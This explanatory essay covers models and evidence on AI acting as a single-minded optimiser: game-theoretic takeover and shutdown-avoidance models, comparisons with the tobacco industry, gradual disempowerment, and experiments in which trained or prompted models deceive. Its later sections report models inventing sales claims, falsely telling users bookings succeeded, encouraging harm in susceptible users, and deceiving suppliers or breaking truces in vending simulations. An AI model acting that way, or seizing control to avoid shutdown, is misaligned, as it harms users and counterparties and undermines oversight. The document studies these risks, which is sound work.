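Growiec and Prettner write the overall probability of catastrophe as

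p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The four terms are the probabilities that AI able to do all human work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals are wrong, and that it resists correction if its goals were right at first. If each is one half, the formula gives about 19 per cent. A third of that comes from AI that started with the right goals. The formula organises people's guesses and is not a forecast.

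Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for growth. In one of their settings, the utility of consuming C times the subsistence level is 1 − 1/C. People who consume ten times that level have a utility of 0.9, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 1. A planner acting for them would therefore accept at most a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction in return for unlimited wealth. If utility has no ceiling, the planner may accept a much higher risk. Growiec and Prettner consider a ceiling more realistic, and they find that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk.

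Growiec and Prettner's equations begin at the moment of takeover, so they do not show when an AI would choose to seize control. The two think it might not have to, since competition could push firms to hand their decisions over to AI voluntarily.

### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether market prices would still keep machines working for people if firms handed over production to them. Every firm in the model runs one machine. People decide how much electricity it gets, so they can always unplug it, but its software decides what it makes. The machine first builds some new machines, each with a copy of its own software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. An efficient machine builds exactly one replacement for itself.

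Suppose a copying error produces software that builds 1.01 machines instead of one. What happens next depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for the altered machines. Firms then lose money by running those machines at full power, so they give them less electricity and the error doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, both kinds get the same price and the same electricity. The altered kind grows by 1 per cent in each generation, or about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations if nothing stops it.

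Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between, where buyers see an imperfect measurement of how many machines each firm has made. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with the probability of an error falling steadily to zero at those limits. Buyers scrap every batch that measures above 1.1, since an efficient machine could not have produced it.

| Machines built per generation | Share of batches scrapped | Growth per generation |
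|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 |

The large error dies out while the small one spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the measurement is perfect, some error will always be small enough to spread. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This happens without anyone taking anything by force, and firms maximise profit throughout.

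The proof requires the largest measurement errors to be vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would scrap 5 per cent of the batches from the 1.01 machines, whose numbers would then fall by about 4 per cent in each generation. In the model, people also cannot correct the software or trace a machine back to a tested original, though real buyers would probably try both.

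*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, objects more broadly to arguments of this kind. Unlike natural selection, the people who decide which AIs to copy have foresight and can choose docile ones, so even a ruthless market might not favour selfish machines. The paper accepts that AIs could be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

### Peace through many small trades

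In Gans's model, the AI weighs what it must give up to gain power against what it can take. It does not consider what people might do to it first, or what it would lose by ending trade with them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) includes both. It describes a game between humanity and an AI whose goals differ from ours. Each side can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other side for good. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack.

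| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent doesn't. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein attribute this prisoner's dilemma partly to current law, under which a company owns its AI and can delete it at will. Threatening the AI with punishment would add little deterrence, because it already expects to be shut down.

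The two sides could promise not to fight, but no court could enforce the promise, since the winner of a war would control the courts. A law against deleting AIs might help if it made obedience worth more to the AI than war. In one version of the game, the AI obeys and gets 1,500 while humans get 3,500. But this depends heavily on the numbers. If attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give up more than 1,000 to make the AI obey. That leaves them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it, so the arrangement fails. The AI also has reason to doubt the humans' promise, because the more generous it is, the more they lose by keeping it.

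Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack ends the game, while trades can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

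The paper leaves out discounting and suggests that including it would generally just mean more trades. But discounting could reverse the result, because a discounted stream of trades has a limited total value, 3/(1 − γ). This exceeds 5,000 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.9994 per trade. With a factor of 0.99, all future trade is worth only 300. Frequent trading would avoid this problem. An AI that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year and trades 1,000 times a year has a factor of about 0.9999 per trade, which makes trade worth about 28,000.

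Trade also does not remove the fear of being attacked first. If humans are going to attack, the AI still does better by attacking too. Suppose lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side and each must decide once whether to trade or fight. Trading is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to trade. If lasting trade is worth 14,000, a 10 per cent chance that the other side will trade is enough. Contract rights could therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and they work better when both sides expect to gain a lot from trade.

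Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The groups in these studies could not easily replace each other's labour or do without each other's goods, but a powerful AI might be able to do both.

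### When the stronger side gains more by taking

The payoff for a successful attack in Salib and Goldstein's game is a single sum, while the gains from trade keep adding up. But an AI that had seized the world's factories would go on making paperclips in them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives the AI this continuing benefit. The AI earns r at each step while it is running, and people shut it down with probability p at each step. It can take control at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can stop it. Its gain from doing so is

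Δ = γr/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, control is worth 99 steps of output before subtracting the cost. The table gives the other values, also in steps of output.

| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of cooperating | Most the AI would pay for control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Nothing |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 |

Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if the AI would lose nothing by taking control. People who foresaw the takeover would try to shut it down first, and the table shows that a greater risk of shutdown makes control more valuable to the AI.

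He assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns the same amount with or without human help. Both assumptions favour seizure. If the chance of shutdown were 1 per cent and a failed takeover left the AI with nothing, it would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to attempt one, even if the attempt used up no resources. If a takeover were certain to succeed and used up no resources, people could still prevent it by making the AI's output about 97 per cent higher than it would be without them.

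Legal protection from shutdown would also lower p, but some experts worry that it would make the off switch illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could balance an AI's rights against human rights, as they already do when two people's rights conflict. The prospect of a fair hearing would reassure an AI that expected to win, but it would be less reassuring to a paperclip maximiser that planned to turn the Earth into paperclips, because it would expect to lose.

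It is harder to say whether human help will stay valuable. Salib and Goldstein appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either repairing a machine or making 1,000 paperclips, and a person needs ten hours for the same repair. The AI gains by hiring her for anything less than 1,000 paperclips, even though it does the repair ten times as fast.

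But this compares hiring her only with leaving her alone, and the AI could also take the land and electricity that keep her alive. If it could use them to make 5,000 clips in those ten hours, and seizing them used up less than about 4,000 clips' worth of resources, it would gain more by seizing them and doing the repair itself. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but not a larger gain than the AI could get by force.

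Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, for which a war would be risky. They accept that a much stronger AI might need nothing from people, and that seizure becomes the best strategy again if people have nothing to offer. Trading away land and metal would keep the peace only until the AI had bought what it wanted. They mention that a system that automatically destroyed valuable resources after a takeover might extend this period. Such a system would make seizure less rewarding, but it could also go off by accident.

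Other proposals rely less on human labour. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs should be able to earn wages and own land, stocks and bonds. He contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's plan, in which AIs still want to employ people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs a right to own the computers they need and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept such a contract only while it was weak, and replies in part that AIs would want the contract to protect them from one another as well as from people.

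An AI might well respect property because it had strong rivals, even after people had become too weak to defend their own. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), which also favours cooperation, concedes that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpassed them. The other AIs would have to enforce it, and they would need a reason to include people. A paperclip maximiser stronger than all its rivals together would have no reason to join the arrangement.

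## How far the comparison with corporations holds

Firms already pursue money on a large scale, and some have changed what people want and fought attempts to restrain them. Several writers conclude that corporations are already narrow optimisers.

### Firms as slow optimisers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes this case in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), an essay for BuzzFeed News. He starts from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks people in the technology industry find this plausible because their own companies try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors. The strawberry AI lacks insight, by which he means the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is good. The people who run companies have this ability, but he argues that markets don't reward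 them for using it.

Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in a talk the same month, *Dude, you broke the Future!* Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, but they all share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company that doesn't goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. A company usually earns money by pursuing its overt goal, but it can also change its surroundings so that money comes in regardless. Car makers, for example, paid lobbyists to obtain laws that favoured cars. Stross counts about 1.25 million road deaths a year among the side effects of the car business.

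Stross credits regulators with making cars safer, but he sees two weaknesses in regulation. Regulators have to hire people who understand the industry, and most of those people come from it. Rules can also arrive too late. The European Union's rule on cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, took effect only in 2011, when other tracking methods were already widespread.

### How the tobacco industry built demand

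The cigarette industry is the best-documented example of a business that shaped demand and resisted correction. In most Western countries, women took up cigarettes some years after men, partly because social norms discouraged them. *The Meanings of Smoking to Women and Their Implications for Cessation* concludes that the industry played a key role in overcoming those norms. In 1927 the makers of Lucky Strike published testimonials from film and stage actresses, one of whom wrote that the cigarettes protected her voice. *Signed, sealed and delivered*, a history of the industry's dealings with Hollywood, quotes *Fortune* magazine, which dated American women's smoking in public from that year. Advertisements in women's magazines linked cigarettes with independence and thinness, and *Feminine Appeals on Cigarette Packs Sold in 14 Countries* gives the slogan "Reach for a Lucky instead of a sweet"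 as an example.

Women's lives were changing in other ways in the 1920s, so advertising alone does not explain why more of them began to smoke. Later surveys provide more systematic evidence. *Marketing of menthol cigarettes and consumer perceptions* reports that adolescents who say they see a lot of cigarette advertising are up to twice as likely to smoke. Smokers may notice cigarette advertisements more, but some of the surveys that followed adolescents over time also linked receptiveness to advertising with starting to smoke.

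Between 1960 and 1990, the death rate from lung cancer among American women rose by more than 500 per cent, according to *Impact and Effectiveness of Legislative Smoking Bans and Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns*. Hayek argued that competition limits any one producer's power over what people want. Cigarette makers competed for smokers, but they all gained when more people smoked, and none gained by publicising the danger.

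### How it fought science and regulation

By 1950 medical journals had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public-relations firm, founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill had persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. The money was meant to support sceptics and create controversy among scientists. By the 1970s the industry was also secretly funding social scientists to argue for the benefits of smoking, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. Philip Morris later planned regional teams of "independent" experts on second-hand smoke. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* quotes the company's plan to have a "coordinating scientist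 and American lawyers" oversee them.

The companies also offered governments weak measures in place of strong ones. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document from a British-based company. The document showed that companies knew voluntary marketing codes didn't work, and promoted them to head off compulsory rules and gain access to governments. Their programmes to prevent youth smoking either had no effect or increased it. In American states considering limits on marketing to young people, the industry ran a campaign that supposedly helped parents keep their children from smoking. *Harmful Marketing* says the campaign's real purpose was to reassure politicians that they did not need to regulate.

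This resembles Holtman's car factory, which lobbied to postpone a correction it could not prevent forever. If a new law would reduce an industry's profit by $1 billion a year, a campaign that costs $100 million is worthwhile when it delays the law by more than about five weeks. The research committee, which later changed its name, lasted 44 years.

*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* explains that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the committee and two similar bodies, and that a 2006 verdict barred American companies from recreating them. Internal documents released through litigation and by whistleblowers eventually exposed the strategy, showing that the companies had known about the dangers of smoking and hidden them. Yet Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* that the companies still attract enough new smokers to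 grow, even though tobacco kills more than eight million people a year.

### Why firms fall short of a paperclip maximiser

A firm can act only through people, and most people will refuse some orders. Tobacco executives did enormous harm, but they also had families, reputations and lives of their own to protect. A board of directors might approve a product that kills customers, but it would hardly approve a plan that would kill the directors themselves.

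Firms are also worse at strategy than their size suggests. A large company can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because its engineers can divide up the work, but strategy is harder to divide. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet.

Suppose everyone in a firm proposes a strategy and the firm adopts the best one. The quality of each proposal is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

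| Number of people | Average quality of the best proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |

The first nine extra people add 15 points, while the last 900 add 7. Colleagues also tend to think alike. If half of the variance comes from something they all share, such as training, the best of 1,000 proposals averages only 123.

Someone then has to recognise the best proposal. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, expert commentators at first thought its most famous move was a mistake. A company that played Go by committee would probably have rejected that move even if an employee had suggested it.

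Extra staff let a firm do more things at once, but each decision still has to wait for somebody to read, think and reply. Because of this delay, governments can sometimes keep up with firms, even though they are slow too. An advanced AI could think much faster than people, run many copies of itself and improve the way it reasons.

Managers' own interests also differ from the firm's. Suppose a crime would bring a company $100 million but carries a 10 per cent chance that the manager who arranges it will go to prison. If her bonus is 0.1 per cent of the extra profit, she gains $100,000. She should refuse unless she would accept less than $1 million to go to prison for certain. An agent that valued only the company's profit would weigh the $100 million against the damage to the company and ignore the manager's risk of prison.

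Stross accepts that real companies pursue several goals, including their stated purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. They also have to deal with rivals and governments whose staff think as fast and as well as their own. A paperclip maximiser much more capable than everyone else would have no such equals.

| | Firm run by people | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| What it values | Mainly profit, along with growth and its managers' own aims | Only the number of paperclips |
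| Customers and workers | It needs both to make money | It needs them only until it can get resources and make clips without them |
| Control | Owners, managers and staff have different interests | All its copies can share one goal |
| Legal exposure | The company risks fines, and individuals risk prison | The law matters only while someone can enforce it |
| Once the goal is met | Owners spend the profit on other things | No number is enough, so it keeps making clips |

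A profit-maximising firm and an output maximiser can choose similar prices while both are growing, but they differ greatly in what they do with the proceeds. Shareholders want profit because they can spend it on goods and services. Money buys these only while there is an economy to supply them, so even a completely selfish shareholder would lose by destroying the economy. Paperclips count towards a paperclip maximiser's goal whether or not anyone is left to use them. An AI that maximised the number in a bank account would be more like the paperclip maximiser than a shareholder, because the number could keep rising after everyone had died.

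### What the likeness can prove

Chiang concludes that fears of superintelligence reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue, and not necessarily a real threat. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, finds this a strange use of an analogy, like noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and deciding that nobody will ever build one. He agrees that companies and AIs can both be optimisers that ignore most of what people value. Everyone at Facebook knows that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values and not act on them.

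Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. They were right about most of the essay, but a likeness between companies and AIs cannot show that AI is safe. Chiang's appeal to insight doesn't show it either, because a paperclip maximiser that reviewed its plan would still judge it by the number of paperclips.

Loukides (2019), in *Maximizing paper clips*, argues that we should learn to control future AI by first bringing present companies under control. Better regulators and courts would probably help with both. However, many methods that work on firms rely on slow decisions, employees with consciences and managers who fear prison, so they may not work on an AI.

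The comparison also creates a problem for people who worry about AI. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, restates the usual argument for existential risk with corporations in place of AI systems:

1. Corporations pursue goals.
2. Their goals conflict with human goals, and it is hard to give them better ones.
3. Corporations can do far more than individuals, so they will take control of the future.

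Anyone who finds this reasoning sufficient should expect corporations to destroy humanity. Grace thinks it identifies real problems with corporations, but few people consider those problems a threat to humanity's survival. One could answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are not clever or coherent enough. She replies that the argument about AI must then include these differences as conditions, so that it excludes corporations.

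This demand is reasonable because a paperclip maximiser meets the conditions by definition, but the systems developers build may not. Grace imagines superintelligent systems that try to raise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In this scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone is never the systems' best strategy.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* questions her choice of comparison, because the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company and we should expect the most powerful organisations to pose the largest risks. Governments have committed genocide and built nuclear arsenals, so the claim that a powerful organisation could endanger humanity seems less absurd when we apply it to them. But governments also consist of people, so we cannot infer from their record what an equally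 powerful organisation without people would do.

### When AI systems run the firm

The comparison becomes closer as companies replace their staff and managers with AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI planned a takeover and each one did what its owner asked. People influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because businesses need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues consider this second kind more important, and easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

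Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people earn 60 of them by working. AI then raises output to 1,200 units, while people's income from wages or state payments stays at 60. If we ignore property income, people now decide how 5 per cent of output is used, down from 60 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, and it could happen while people remained comfortable. If AI companies also bid up the price of land and electricity twelvefold, people's income would buy only a twelfth as much of either. Some people might then be unable to meet basic needs even though the economy was very rich, which is *absolute disempowerment*.

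The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Replacing police and soldiers with AI would also remove the possibility of humans refusing an order.

Competition, which normally restrains a firm, could speed up this change by pushing companies to replace their human managers, as Growiec and Prettner also suggest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise describes a loss of control through many small decisions that each save time or money. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people would probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams won while producing work that reflected human values less well, the drift could begin before any company had fully automated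 its management.

Human shareholders might still own the companies, but Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubts that ownership would give them much control. Profit is a fairly good proxy for how much a company does for its customers as long as the easiest way to make money is to sell people things that help them. But machines can try a huge number of other strategies and keep whichever ones earn more. Christiano expects profit eventually to come mostly from "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". Investors who tried to use their wealth to improve the world would be surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

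Christiano expects people to repair such proxies for a while, until the economy becomes too complex for them to understand. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals would then work against any large reform. He also describes a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well only while it benefits them. An automated company, for example, might take its investors' money and disappear. He admits that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether the AIs' purposes were worse than shareholders'.

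The tobacco case helps show which limits on corporations would still apply to a company run by AI. An AI-run cigarette company could test thousands of messages and write a different one for each customer. It could produce doubtful research in far greater quantities than Hill's committee did. It might have no employee willing to leak documents, unless developers had trained its AI systems to report wrongdoing. Those systems might keep fuller records than human executives do, and a court could order the company to hand over the records, but people would need help to read them all. Fines would still reduce the company's profit. Prison would deter only the human directors and owners, who might know little about what the company was doing. The company would still need living smokers with money to spend, although a company that sold to other AI-run businesses would not need human customers.

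*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes placing AI agents inside corporations with human owners so that the law can keep the agents accountable. It considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment, and replies that governments could tax these corporations and support people who lost their jobs, and that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. A human owner would also have little reason to let an AI spend the corporation's assets on goals of its own. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that people might keep the vote, but doubt it would matter as much once politicians relied on AI to write and interpret the law. They don't claim to have a solution, but suggest measuring the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

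*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is more hopeful, and offers a framework in which people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Similarly, in today's markets a customer can reliably buy coffee without directing the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it. Kulveit and colleagues use the same example to explain their worry, because the arrangement works only while the customer has money, which most people earn by working.

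Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating technology as the main force in history. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so he expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but he does not promise that the conflict would end well. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* is more pessimistic, arguing that institutions are already too weak to correct their course and that this weakness will help dependence on AI become established.

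Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did. People did resist the tobacco industry and won important victories in court. This took more than forty years, even though the industry's managers and lobbyists could work no faster than their opponents.

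## What current AI systems do when told to maximise one measure

Language models already write advertisements, run simulated shops and work for days on technical problems, so researchers can give a model one measure to raise, such as sales or a bank balance, and watch what it does. In some experiments, researchers name the measure in the prompt, the written instructions to the model, while in others they test a model that was rewarded in training for raising it, and this difference affects what the results mean. A model can also take steps that neither its instructions nor its training reward called for, and arguments about the paperclip maximiser are meant to predict such steps.

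### Training on sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales version, the training went as follows:

1. The model read the description of a real electronics product and wrote two sales pitches for it.
2. Twenty simulated customers, all played by another language model, commented on the pitches and chose between them.
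3. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

The other versions replaced the products and customers with election candidates and voters, or with news stories and social media users. The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. After training, a separate model checked the models' messages about new products, candidates and stories for false claims. The table gives the results for the variant with comments. If training had no effect, a model would win half its contests against its untrained version.

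| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70%, 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78%, 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66%, 4.79% |

Training rewarded the models only for being chosen. False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts had forbidden them. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, but the product description did not mention the material.

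Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's false sales claims rose by 14 per cent, which is an extra three or four pitches in 1,024. Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. El and Zou's summary pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen.

The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou described people by age, income and education instead of by life story, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased. On average, though, election disinformation did not change, and messages encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

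It is also unclear how many of the false claims helped to win anyone over. One trained model changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is unlikely to attract more readers. The simulated audience had no way to check such details, so errors in them carried no penalty. El and Zou suggest that real users might notice some fabrications and penalise them.

Human participants compared product descriptions written by one of the trained models with those written by the untrained model. They preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the rate in the simulation. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the test measured which text was more persuasive, not whether anyone came to want more products.

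El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through the company's service, but the service rejected the material. They found no comparable barrier to training a model for sales or engagement.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

A company can also train a chatbot on approval from its users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). The model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

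In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful and approved if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users who did. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and gave them bad advice, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

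Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, one that gives everyone encouragement earns two, and one that can tell the users apart and gives each what they approve of earns all 100.

The simulated users' background descriptions made this easier by implying that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers report that the effect remained when they removed this clue.

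The therapist chatbot identified users who were already susceptible. A third setting is closer to the simulated recommender systems that changed people's tastes. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice goes well for everyone in the short term.

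The first of the two main safeguards the researchers tried was mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the therapist from encouraging harm. But they improved its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

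The other safeguard used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it led the chatbot to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and start talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Soares and colleagues had warned that penalising deception could have this kind of result.

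When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning is poor evidence of what causes a model's behaviour, so it does not show whether the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. However, all the users were simulated, and the models are now old. Under the theory of changing preferences, a longer horizon should make manipulation worse. The study did not find this, but training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to test the idea properly.

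### Persuading real people

Language models can change people's opinions when asked to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Extra training in persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27 per cent more so. Personalising the arguments and using a bigger model made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

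The researchers chose persuasion as the goal, so these figures measure ability and do not show that a model would try to change people's opinions for reasons of its own. Dai and Koh's advertiser gained so much because it could adjust each buyer's wants separately, but personalisation had only a weak effect here. If tailoring arguments adds little, an AI seller would have to rely more on messages that work on almost everybody.

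### Running a business for profit

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on long jobs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The prompt gives the model its goal, and its score is its bank balance at the end. The model starts with $500, buys stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices. Some of the suppliers are adversarial, according to a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research institute, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. Because the score counts money rather than cans sold, the model's task resembles that of a profit-maximising firm.

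The first models to attempt the vending machine task were too erratic to count as maximisers. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper on the original version of the task, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that the business had closed, and later complained about fees charged after the closure. In other runs the same model managed the machine well.

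Newer models stay in business, and how they behave is now the more interesting result. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported six runs for each of three new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported deception of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
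| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms |

The three models also competed in four games with their machines at the same location. They did not collude on prices.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes a similar contest in July, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on a busy street in a simulated San Francisco. The models could email one another under human names. They knew that their rivals were AI systems, but not which model was behind each name.

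GPT-5.6 Sol and its competitors all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and it proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked the management to penalise Opus 5.

A seller can briefly make more money by undercutting the agreed price. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles from the cheapest machine, or split their purchases equally if prices are the same. A seller that keeps to the agreed price of $2.15 sells 100 bottles and makes $65. If it charges a cent less, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Once the others match its price, each sells 100 bottles and makes $64. A price agreement between sellers like these will not last unless they expect to gain from future cooperation or can punish cheating.

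TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for the rival GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers, and it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six rounds of the contest. At one point it flagged price fixing as a possible breach of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later returned to similar schemes.

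The models were told to make more money than their rivals. They were not told to lie, but the set-up gave them little reason not to. They could write to their management for help, but management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, and it never acted. As TechRepublic points out, an agent may learn that complaints and ethical limits make no difference to the outcome.

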